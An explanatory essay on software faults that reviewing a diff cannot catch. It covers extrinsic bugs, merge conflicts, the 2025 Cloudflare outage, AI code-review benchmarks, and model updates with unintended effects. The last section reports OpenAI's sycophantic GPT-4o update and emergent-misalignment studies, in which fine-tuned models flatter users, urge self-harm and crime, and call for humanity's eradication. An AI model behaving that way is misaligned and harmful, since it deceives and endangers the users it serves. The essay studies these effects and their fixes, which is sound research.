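Even developers can be wrong about what introduced a bug. When Kondo and colleagues asked an AI agent to trace 79 bugs, some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the developers' labels or disagreements about what counts as introducing a bug. After the researchers repaired the dataset, the agent's score rose from 0.771 to 0.938 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the two kinds of accuracy above. Programmers could disagree in the same way about the shop's crash, since a strict one might blame `average_price` instead of `can_save`.

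All these methods start from a fix and look for the earlier change that introduced the bug, which works only if there was one. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) reports 45 Mozilla bugs for which no such change existed. A study that relies on tracing must either omit these bugs or attribute them to a change that didn't cause them, so it can't show how often a program fails without having been changed.

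## Failures in code that nobody changed

A program can stop working even if nobody has edited it. In OpenStack, a large open-source system for running cloud services, about one bug in six was not introduced by any change in the project's history. A change can also cause a failure in code it didn't touch. In November 2025, a change to database permissions brought down much of Cloudflare's network by triggering a failure in code that nobody had edited. Reviewers reading a diff can't easily prevent either kind of failure, and dependency tracing, tests and gradual releases catch only some of them.

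### Bugs that no change introduced

Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, sorted 1,880 OpenStack issues that an earlier study had treated as bugs. They call a bug intrinsic if a change in the project's own history introduced it, and extrinsic if none did. Of the issues, 548 were not bugs in the program but things like tidying up or typos in comments. Another 1,120 were intrinsic bugs and 212 were extrinsic, so 16 per cent of the real bugs were extrinsic.

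To tell the two apart, they relied on a thought experiment from the group's earlier work. It imagines a test that fails whenever the bug is present, given what each past version of the program was supposed to do at the time and which outside software it used. Starting from the fix, they would run the test on one earlier version after another until it passed. The bug first appeared in the last version to fail on the way back. If the test fails there because the new code is wrong, that change introduced the bug. If the code was right when it was written, and only the requirements or the outside software have changed since, no change introduced it.

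The group first tried this on 57 bugs in Nova, a part of OpenStack, and 59 in the search engine ElasticSearch. Twelve of the Nova bugs (21 per cent) and five of the ElasticSearch bugs (9 per cent) had no introducing change. The researchers couldn't decide about another 16, so the share for both projects together is between 15 and 28 per cent. Nobody can write such a test for every old version of a program, so the researchers, who were not expert developers of either project, used bug reports and developers' discussions to judge what the result would have been.

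One of the ElasticSearch bugs appeared in code that was correct when it was written. The program downloaded plugins through GitHub's API, the interface that lets other programs request data from the site. About seven months later, GitHub changed the API and the downloads stopped working. The same version of ElasticSearch would have passed the test the day before the change and failed it the day after. Other bugs came from a faulty outside library or a new version of Windows. In these cases, the project's reviewers had no diff to read because the change was in someone else's software.

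Some of the other cases look more like the shop's crash. A Nova developer added a condition that required extra information, which many existing calls didn't supply because nothing had needed it before. Later, Nova gained a new version of its API, and older code kept giving out the same link for both versions. The researchers attributed the first bug to a changed requirement and the second to the way the code had evolved, so neither counts as having an introducing change. But both are interaction faults, because a programmer on the project changed something and unchanged code failed as a result. The share of extrinsic bugs therefore includes problems between old and new code as well as problems from outside the project.

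The shop's crash could go in either category. The imaginary test would point to the change to `can_save`, but someone would still have to decide whether the new line was wrong or the shop's requirements had changed.

The OpenStack figure of 16 per cent is probably too low, because the researchers classed a bug as intrinsic if there was no evidence that it was extrinsic. They also started from a list that included only bugs for which an automatic method had identified at least one change as a possible cause. After they removed the 212 extrinsic bugs, 561 changes were no longer suspected of causing a bug.

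Removing the extrinsic bugs also changed what the data suggested about code review. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues rebuilt models that predict which changes will introduce bugs, training a new one for each three-month period. Measures of review accounted for up to 59 per cent of a model's explanatory power when the extrinsic bugs were included, but only up to 26 per cent when they were removed. Some of the apparent link between review and bugs may therefore have come from bugs that no reviewer could have caught.

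### Two correct changes that are wrong together

Programmers on a large project work at the same time, each starting from a recent copy of the main version. Two of them may make changes that are each correct against that copy but wrong in combination. Researchers call this a semantic merge conflict. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, give an example inspired by jsoup, an open-source Java project. A method that cleans up text removes extra spaces twice, once directly and once through another method. Two programmers notice the waste, and each deletes a different call:

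```
 void cleanText() {
     removeDuplicatedWords();
     removeComments();
-    normalizeWhitespace();     // deleted by one programmer
 }

 void removeDuplicatedWords() {
     ...
-    normalizeWhitespace();     // deleted by the other
 }
```

The deletions are on different lines, so the merging tool combines them without complaint, and the program no longer removes extra spaces at all.

Reading beyond the diff would not have helped here, because the conflicting change was not yet in the main version. A careful reviewer of the deletion in `cleanText` might check whether anything else still removes the spaces. They would find the other call in `removeDuplicatedWords` and approve the change with more confidence than someone who had read only the diff.

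Tests can also check code that is out of date. *Detecting Higher-Order Merge Conflicts in Large Software Projects* (Wuensche, Andrzejak and Schwedes, 2020) studied SAP HANA, a database with over 30 million lines of code and about 800 changes on a normal working day. Testing a change before it joins the main version often takes several hours. Other changes join in the meantime, so the combination that was tested is no longer current. Testing the changes one after another would solve this, but even at an hour each, a day's changes would take more than a month.

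Estimates of how often such conflicts occur vary greatly. The table separates merges that broke the build, meaning the computer could no longer turn the code into a program it could run, from merges after which the program built but failed its tests. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) supplies the data on Git, Perl5 and Voldemort. The data on the 422 projects come from a study by Accioly and colleagues, as summarised by Wuensche and colleagues.

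| Projects | Merges | Failed to build | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git, Perl5 and Voldemort | 1,694 | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| 422 projects | 64,445 | 0.13% | 0.008% |
| SAP HANA, build failures | 14,270 | 0.4% | not counted |
| SAP HANA, test failures | 1,489 | not counted | none found |

The highest and lowest rates of test failure differ by a factor of about 800. The gap looks even wider in the published comparison, because Wuensche and colleagues cite Brun and colleagues' study of Git, Perl5 and Voldemort as finding test conflicts in 27 per cent of 399 merges. In fact, 399 is the number of conflicts of all kinds. The 109 test failures were 27 per cent of those conflicts and 6.4 per cent of the merges. Brun and colleagues once describe the 399 as clean merges, which may have caused the error. Nearly half of the failures were in Perl5, which had only 185 merges.

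Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how researchers counted. *Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions* (2024) notes that a test that fails after a merge may already have been failing before it. Accioly and colleagues left out merges where an earlier version already had errors, and they regard their figures as a lower bound. A test may also fail only because it is out of date. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) reports that a search of 35 projects found only four conflicts that affected how a program behaved. In three of them, one programmer had added a test that didn't match code another had updated.

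The SAP study found no conflicts in 1,489 merges, but that doesn't rule them out. Wuensche and colleagues used a tool to flag suspicious pairs of changes, then looked for a matching bug report that was filed in the two weeks after the merge and had since been resolved. They would have missed any conflict that the tool didn't flag or that took a month to cause trouble. Even if their search had been perfect, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent.

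Build failures are easier to count, and 54 of them reached SAP HANA's main version in 22 months. They are also less dangerous, since the next build reveals them. Conflicts that neither the build nor any test detects matter most to users, but none of these studies could count them directly.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, many visitors to those websites got error pages. The company's post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025), traces the outage to a change unrelated to delivering pages.

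The network gives each request a score for how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program, instead of a person. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 60 traits of the request, called features. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file listing the features, and the file went out to machines across the whole network. Slightly reformatted, the query was:

```
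SELECT name, type
FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
ORDER BY name;
```

The query lists the columns of a table with a certain name, but doesn't specify which database the table is in. Users of Cloudflare's system worked with a database called `default`, while a second database, `r0`, stored the underlying data. Users could already reach the data in `r0` indirectly, but a query like this listed only the columns in `default`.

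At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that made users' access to `r0` explicit, as part of work on security and reliability. The query now returned columns from both databases, which duplicated features in the file and made it much larger.

The proxy, the program that handled web traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. (The list must have more than tripled from its original 60 features, although the post-mortem also describes the file as doubling in size.) The proxy's code for loading the file did not handle the resulting error, so the program crashed. Within half an hour of the permission change, visitors were seeing error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

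A reviewer of the permission change would have seen users gain explicit access to tables they could already read indirectly. The change worked as intended and made the database's query results more accurate. Nothing in it concerned bots, and the proxy that crashed was a different program on different machines.

Two old assumptions turned this into an outage. Whoever wrote the query assumed it would return only columns from `default`, and whoever wrote the proxy code assumed a file from Cloudflare's own systems would never contain more than 200 features. If either assumption had been true, or if the code had checked for the exception, visitors would have noticed nothing. As with `average_price`, the old code was arguably always defective.

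The problem would have been much easier to spot by comparing two versions of the feature file than by reading the permission change, because the new file listed features more than once. But a computer generated the file every five minutes, and nobody reviewed it before it went out.

### How common are interaction faults?

Nobody knows how common interaction faults are, and the available figures measure only related things. Kondo and colleagues found that more than 13 per cent of fixes in Linux had no file in common with the change that caused the fault. That figure includes some mistakes that were visible in the change itself, such as an incomplete renaming, and leaves out interactions within a single file. OpenStack's 16 per cent includes bugs that came from other people's software, and the merge studies cover only conflicts between changes made at the same time. None of these figures, alone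 or added together, gives the rate of interaction faults.

We can't calculate a rate from the Cloudflare outage either, because it is one failure and we don't know how many similar permission changes did no harm. It also attracted attention because it was the company's worst outage since 2019. Companies are less likely to publish detailed explanations of similar faults that cause small failures, and they may never diagnose some of them.

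### Tracing what depends on a change

One remedy is impact analysis, which traces what else in a program a change might affect. *Change Impact Graphs*, by German, Hassan and Robles, proposes using it to investigate failures in unchanged code. The method identifies the functions that changed during a chosen period and traces their effects through the rest of the program. That could help the shop's programmer after the nightly report crashes, but a reviewer needs the information before approving the change.

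The tool that Wuensche and colleagues built for SAP HANA maps which functions call each other and checks changes before they are merged. It warns if two pending changes affect the same function, if one changed function calls another, or if an unchanged function calls both. Among the 34 build conflicts whose cause the team could establish, it correctly identified at least part of 21, or 62 per cent. It found all 11 conflicts where a function's inputs or outputs had changed, but only half of the 16 where something had been renamed or removed. In a trial on changes waiting for tests to finish, two of 22 runs raised an alarm, and neither led to a confirmed conflict.

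The researchers looked only at direct calls when searching for test conflicts, to avoid producing too many warnings. About 85 per cent of the program's 760,000 named parts belonged to a single connected network, and if a tool follows long enough chains of calls, the dependencies of all changes eventually overlap. The reviewer would then have to read most of the program. Checking only direct calls keeps the list of warnings short but misses more distant connections.

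A map of function calls also doesn't show connections that don't involve a call, such as the one between `can_save` and `average_price`. At Cloudflare, the connection ran from a permission to a query, then through a file to a limit in another program. But the engineers intended to make more of the database's descriptions visible to users, so they could have searched for queries that read those descriptions, and might have found the bot query. Someone would still have had to notice that the query didn't name a database, and work out what a longer list would do to the proxy.

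### Tests and staged releases

Regression tests check that things that used to work still do. Because they run the program, they can reveal an interaction that nobody reading the diff would have thought of, but only in situations the tests cover. Separate tests of Cloudflare's new permissions and of the proxy with the usual 60 features would both have passed. To catch the fault, a test had to run the query under the new permissions and load the resulting file into the proxy. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but by then visitors were already getting errors.

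Da Silva and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by generating tests automatically. Their tool runs each test on the original program, each programmer's version and the merged version. If a test fails only on the merged version, the two programmers' changes probably interfere with each other. In the text-cleaning example, a test would expose the problem if its input phrase contained a double space, but not if it contained only single spaces.

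With the best combination of methods, the tool detected nine of 28 conflicts in a set of 85 pairs of changes, with few false alarms. It often missed conflicts because the generated tests didn't create suitable data or didn't check the part of the result that was wrong. These were also relatively favourable cases, since both changes in every pair affected the same method, constructor or field. To find the shop's fault, a tool would have to connect functions in different files, only one of which had changed.

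A staged release puts a new version on a few machines first and continues only if they keep working, which limits the damage from faults that earlier checks miss. Cloudflare was rolling out its permission change gradually, but it sent the feature file to the whole network within minutes to react quickly to new bots. A fault in part of the database could therefore reach every machine that used the file.

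The gradual rollout made the problem harder to diagnose. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering as good and bad files alternated. At first, this unusual pattern helped convince the engineers that they were under attack.

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, another outage affected 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing a repeat. InfoQ (2026) reports that this outage also followed a configuration change that spread almost instantly, and that the plan requires such changes to go out in stages with automatic rollback, as new software already did. Cloudflare announced in May that the work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). The plan is a sensible response to both outages, but its completion doesn't show what share of faults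 it will catch.

Staging works best when a failure is quick and obvious. Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which didn't crash when it received the oversized file but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people, and monitoring that checked only for error pages would have missed the problem. Staging could also miss the shop's fault, because a release that began in the morning and finished in the afternoon would be complete before the nightly report ran.

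### Checking code when nothing has changed

Companies usually run all these checks when they make a change, so the checks may come too late when GitHub alters its API. ElasticSearch's developers could run a test against the real GitHub every night, whether or not they had edited anything. Auditing a whole program every year or so could also find inherited faults that no longer appear in any diff.

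But at Fagan's planning rate, a team would need 200,000 hours to inspect SAP HANA. Looking for one kind of assumption throughout a system is more realistic. After the November outage, Cloudflare set out to review how every module of its proxy handles errors, and to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. A review like that could have found the unhandled error before the outage, without anyone predicting which change would trigger it. The auditors would have had to ask what the code does in situations that had never occurred, such as a file exceeding the limit of 200 features, which until that morning had seemed generous for a file with 60.

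## Automated reviewers with and without context beyond the diff

People who read a diff may miss a defect because their attention runs out, or because the diff doesn't show them what they need to know. AI reviewers can help separate these explanations, since they don't get tired and researchers can control what they receive. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, AI reviewers missed many problems that were visible in the diff, so tiredness can't be the only reason. Giving them more of the program seldom helped much and sometimes lowered their scores. But this is weak evidence about the value of context, because most of these benchmarks use human reviewers' comments as the correct answers, and those reviewers may have missed the same defects.

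### Missing what the diff shows

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for at least one substantial change in half of them and for none in the other half. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the requests from the reviewers' discussions, and five graduate students checked the results. About 32 per cent of the requests concerned what the program does, and the rest concerned matters such as its structure.

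A second model scores an AI reviewer by comparing its comments with the human reviewers' requests. Recall is the share of requests that the comments cover, and precision is the share of comments that match a request. Recall would equal the share of defects detected only if the human reviewers had noticed every defect and requested nothing else.

Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 13.9 per cent of the requests when it reviewed each pull request once. When it reviewed each one ten times and merged its reports, recall rose to 30.4 per cent, while precision stayed at about 17 per cent. The input was the same every time, so a single review missed many problems the model could find without more context.

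The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 38 per cent on pull requests with a single request, but only 9 per cent on those with five or more. It wrote about 1.3 comments per pull request on average, so it was unlikely to cover five requests.

Automated reviewers also do worse on large diffs, even though they don't get tired. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. F1 was 15 times lower for large diffs than for small ones. Size may not be the only cause, since large diffs may also contain harder problems, and the studies of human reviewers have the same limitation. The models' F1 was 0.847 on artificial pull requests but 0.066 on real ones, so success on artificial examples is a poor guide to everyday reviewing.

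### Choosing what else to show

Yang and colleagues see a "context gap" in AI reviewing, because models often review code without information about a project's history or architecture. Large programs are usually too long to give to a model whole, so a tool has to select which parts to include.

The simplest context to add is the code around the change. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the smallest function or class enclosing each block of changed lines, along with descriptions of the pull request and the problem it was meant to solve. The descriptions often improved results more than the surrounding code did, which is consistent with Microsoft's reviewers wanting to know the reason for a change.

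Other tools look at code further from the change. Some follow function calls or the `import` statements that connect files. Others use text search, which ranks code by the words it shares with the change, or embedding search, which converts each piece of code into a list of numbers that is similar for pieces with similar meanings, then picks the pieces closest to the change. Others use an agent, a model that selects which files to open and what to search for.

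For the change to `can_save`, the enclosing function would add almost nothing, and following calls wouldn't lead to `average_price`. A text search might find `average_price`, since both functions contain the word `items`. But hundreds of other functions in a shop's program would contain it too, so a search that returns only the top three results would probably miss the right one. An agent could open the right file, but like a human reviewer, it would need a reason to look there.

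### The diff alone or the whole repository

Zeng and colleagues compared a single prompt, containing the diff and the pull request's description, with an agent that could explore the repository. They published these results for two models from 2025:

| Model and method | Comments per pull request | Recall | Precision | False alarms per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single prompt | 2.5 | 21% | 8% | 2.3 |
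| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 1.8 | 19% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single prompt | 1.4 | 14% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agent | 2.6 | 23% | 8% | 2.3 |

Exploring the repository seems to have helped Claude and slightly hurt Gemini. But when run as agents, Claude wrote nearly twice as many comments and Gemini wrote about a quarter fewer. A reviewer that comments more will usually match more requests, so we can't tell how much of either difference came from the extra context.

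Zeng and colleagues also read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's false alarms and attributed 48 of them to a lack of contextual understanding, which isn't quite the same as a lack of context. In one example, the model flagged a value that might have the wrong type, although the same change had set it to the right type.

A newer benchmark tests the effect of context more directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, collected 1,505 problems from 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, and had engineers label how much context a reviewer needs to raise each one. For 754 of them the block of changed lines is enough, 518 require the rest of the file, and 233 require information from outside the file. The table shows how many of those 233 each model found:

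| Model | No added code | Text search | Embedding search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 39% | 41% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 34% | 33% | 8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 21% | 19% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 40% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 18% | 19% | 18% | 6% |

The two kinds of search made a difference of only three percentage points, or seven problems. More surprisingly, GPT-5.2 found 43 per cent of the problems labelled as needing more than the changed lines without any added code, not far below the 51 per cent it found of those needing only the changed lines. The pull request's title and description, which the models always received, may sometimes have been enough. A model can also guess from a diff that something elsewhere might break, and some problems may have been labelled as needing more context than they do.

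The agents found far fewer problems, but they also wrote far fewer comments. For every 19 comments Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote with no added code, it wrote about one as an agent. Its recall for all 1,505 problems fell from 43 per cent to between 10 and 14 per cent (the published tables disagree), while its precision rose from 9 to 40 per cent. GPT-5.2's precision rose only from 7 to 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may focus too much on code elsewhere and overlook obvious problems in the diff. That is possible, but an agent that reported only high-confidence problems would produce much the same pattern, at least in Claude's case.

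### When more context lowers the score

*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 601 Python reviewing tasks, using a text search to add one, three or five files to the prompt. The scores, from 0 to 100, combine an AI judge's rating of the review with how closely the review matches the human comments in wording and location. Six of the seven models scored lowest with five files. Between one file and five, DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 48 to 36 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51 to 42. GPT-5 rose from 45 to 50 with three files and then fell to 40 with five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 52.

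Guo and colleagues attribute the drops in score to irrelevant or redundant code. Their results suggest that the later files lowered the scores, but the team didn't test the models with the diff alone, so we can't tell whether the first file helped. The scores also don't show whether the models found fewer problems or wrote worse comments about them.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) came closer to a comparison with the diff alone. It tested eight models on 100 of the benchmark's 350 pull requests: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Large 3, Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek V3. Given the diff and a short AI-written summary, the models each found between 21 and 31 per cent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Across all the conditions, between 19 and 42 per cent of a model's comments made false claims or referred to code it hadn't been given.

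Kumar then added code from the changed files and related ones, and finally an outline of the tests. All eight models scored lower overall with the added material. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.135 with the extra code, and to 0.122 with the test outline as well. Its score on problems involving unchanged code in the same file, where the extra code should have helped most, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

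Kumar blames attention dilution, meaning that a model uses the important parts of its input less effectively when other material surrounds them. This explanation is plausible for a prompt with five whole files, but less so here, because the longest prompts had about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), only 500 more than the shortest. Even the diff was often incomplete, since prompts included at most four changed files and at least half of the benchmark's pull requests change six or more.

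Kumar published detection rates only for the shortest prompts. The overall score also depends on false claims, repetition and the share of comments that match human ones. A model's score could therefore fall if the added code helped it find real problems that no human reviewer had mentioned. A fairer test would add either the function a reviewer needs or the same amount of unrelated code, and compare detection rates.

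The paper concludes that AI reviewers still perform far below human experts, but it didn't test any people. It estimates the gap by assuming that a second human reviewer would find 50 to 70 per cent of the issues, citing Bacchelli and Bird. However, Bacchelli and Bird's study examined what review comments were about, not what share of problems reviewers find.

None of these scores measure the ability of current models. In the experiments that varied the context, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in early 2026. Both companies have since released stronger models that none of these papers tested. Even the older models differed widely. Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models with a single elaborate prompt, and GPT-5 had the highest recall, at 36 per cent overall and 65 per cent for requests about what the program does. They didn't run GPT-5 as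 an agent, so we don't know whether exploring the repository would have helped it.

### Answers taken from human comments

Zeng, Guo and Kumar all took their reference answers from people's comments on pull requests. If reviewers habitually miss some kind of defect, the answers will miss it too. Suppose the shop's reviewer approved the change to `can_save` without comment. An AI reviewer that warned about empty orders in the nightly report would get no credit, and in SWR-Bench the warning would count as a false alarm.

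Zeng and colleagues used the SZZ method to find and remove pull requests in which reviewers seemed to have missed a problem that somebody fixed later. This made false alarms easier to count, since any comment on an apparently clean pull request could be treated as wrong. But it also removed known latent bugs, which would have been among the best tests of whether context helps.

Only 391 of the 1,505 problems in AACR-Bench came from human comments. Zhang and colleagues found the other 1,114 by having six models review the same pull requests and asking 80 engineers to check the results. The published counts imply that the models raised only 31 of the 391 problems found by people. If the human comments had been the only reference, over a thousand correct model comments would have looked like false alarms.

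These extra answers are also biased. Five of the six models were also tested, so part of the answer key came from their own reviews, which probably raises their recall. The key still omits defects that neither people nor models noticed. A longer list of problems also doesn't necessarily include more of the serious ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a finding that people who reviewed code with AI help reported a greater number of minor issues but not of severe defects.

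Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human reviewers' comments into automatic tests. A coding agent revises the program following the AI reviewer's comments, and a test checks whether the revision fixes the problem the human reviewer raised. Claude Code, Codex, Devin and PR-Agent together solved only about 40 per cent of the tasks. But a test may accept only the human reviewer's solution. In one case, Claude Code pointed out that a 200-character limit was too short but failed because it suggested a higher limit, while the human reviewer had wanted a field type with no limit.

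Running a test is more objective than comparing comments, but these tests still cover only problems that a reviewer noticed. Yang, Yang and colleagues avoided this limitation with their 265 changes containing security flaws, because working attacks confirmed most of the flaws. Such a benchmark can include flaws that every reviewer missed, as long as somebody discovered them later.

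## Model updates that caused harm outside the intended change

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Earlier that year, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could lead it to recommend crimes when people asked about something else. In both cases, a change aimed at one behaviour affected others, much as the change to `can_save` broke the shop's nightly report. But neither case is exactly the same as a reviewer missing a problem by reading only a diff, because OpenAI had tested the whole updated model, and anyone who read the insecure code would have had good reason to object to it.

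### The update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Staff tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them in one new model, and evaluated that model for release.

The April update included changes to how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and user feedback, and to how fresh its data was. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post-mortem from a few days earlier, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.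 By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

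As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points higher than a flattering one. Two changes to the training each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.8 points, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 points. The model then learns to flatter, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

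### What each check covered

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | One adjustment at a time | Each looked beneficial |
| Offline tests | Combined model: maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Combined model: mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing | Combined model, in conversation with experts | Some felt it was "slightly" off |
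| User trial | Combined model, with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Only the separate tests focused on the intended improvements. The other four checks covered the combined model, so they could have caught an interaction between the changes, but none specifically measured flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

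The user trial was also likely to favour the updated model whether or not its answers were good for people. The update had just trained the model to earn better ratings, and the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model.

The expert testers did not name flattery as a problem, though some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against good numbers, and it relied on the numbers. With hindsight, it called this the wrong decision. But OpenAI didn't report in its post-mortem how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how much weight their unease deserved.

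OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, because "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Most of these measures are broader checks of the finished model, so they might have stopped this release but wouldn't show which combination of changes was responsible.

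### Was the combination to blame?

If OpenAI is right, this was an interaction fault, in which changes that were harmless separately did damage when combined with each other and an unchanged reward signal. But the company called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Neither post-mortem reports an experiment in which OpenAI trained the model with one change left out.

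Each change looked beneficial separately, but this also means little if nobody was measuring flattery. The new feedback signal alone might have made the model more flattering, and the separate tests would have missed this for the same reason the later ones did. The flattery would then be an introduced fault. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a reviewer might have foreseen the problem from a description of that change alone. Training one model with only the feedback signal and another with all the other changes would help settle the question.

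The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer post-mortem to a good one about a software outage. OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually open, but the company could only say which changes it suspected, whereas Cloudflare's engineers traced their outage to a particular query and limit.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The clearest experiments on harm outside an intended change began with Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect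 emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behavior conflicts with what its developers or users want, and in these experiments the term mostly means malicious or harmful answers.

As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) puts the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers at 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the effect spread. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such models can still refuse directly harmful requests, so the fine-tuning had not simply removed the model's ability to refuse.

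Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned each model on one set of answers, then asked it 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate model graded the responses, counting those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical actions.

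Models trained on wrong answers became misaligned, while models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not, so the subject of the training data can't explain the difference. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o lists freelance work first, but after fine-tuning on bad car maintenance advice, it lists robbing a bank first.

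The effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment almost to zero by fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict this from the training data. They were like someone who reads the change to `can_save` without knowing about the nightly report, except that someone could show that reader the other file, and there was no equivalent to show the experts.

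### Features from before the fine-tuning

To find out why bad advice had such broad effects, Wang and colleagues looked for existing parts of the model that fine-tuning had made more active. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that often correspond to a recognisable kind of content. They trained it on an early version of GPT-4o that had learned from ordinary text but had not yet been taught to act as an assistant. It produced 2.1 million features.

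Wang and colleagues kept this list of features fixed and measured how active each one was in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked 1,000 features, mainly by how much their activity had increased, and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity while it writes. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer.

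This is good evidence that the feature existed before the fine-tuning. The tool was trained only on the early model, where the feature already responded to villains in ordinary documents. Steering the original GPT-4o worked without changing any weights, so the rest of the model must already have been able to turn that pattern into malicious answers. Steering also made the bad advice in the training data more probable, which suggests that fine-tuning would strengthen the feature because doing so is an easy way to fit the data.

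However, a tool trained only on the old model can't list features that fine-tuning creates. The experiment shows that old features played a large part, but it doesn't rule out new ones. Subtracting the toxic persona feature almost eliminated the harmful behavior in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so there may be other causes.

Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature whose activity fell most was associated with ChatGPT's usual tone. This feature was most active where the assistant starts to answer. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. As in OpenAI's account of the flattering update, something that had restrained bad behaviour was still present but had less influence.

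### Replications and results from 2026

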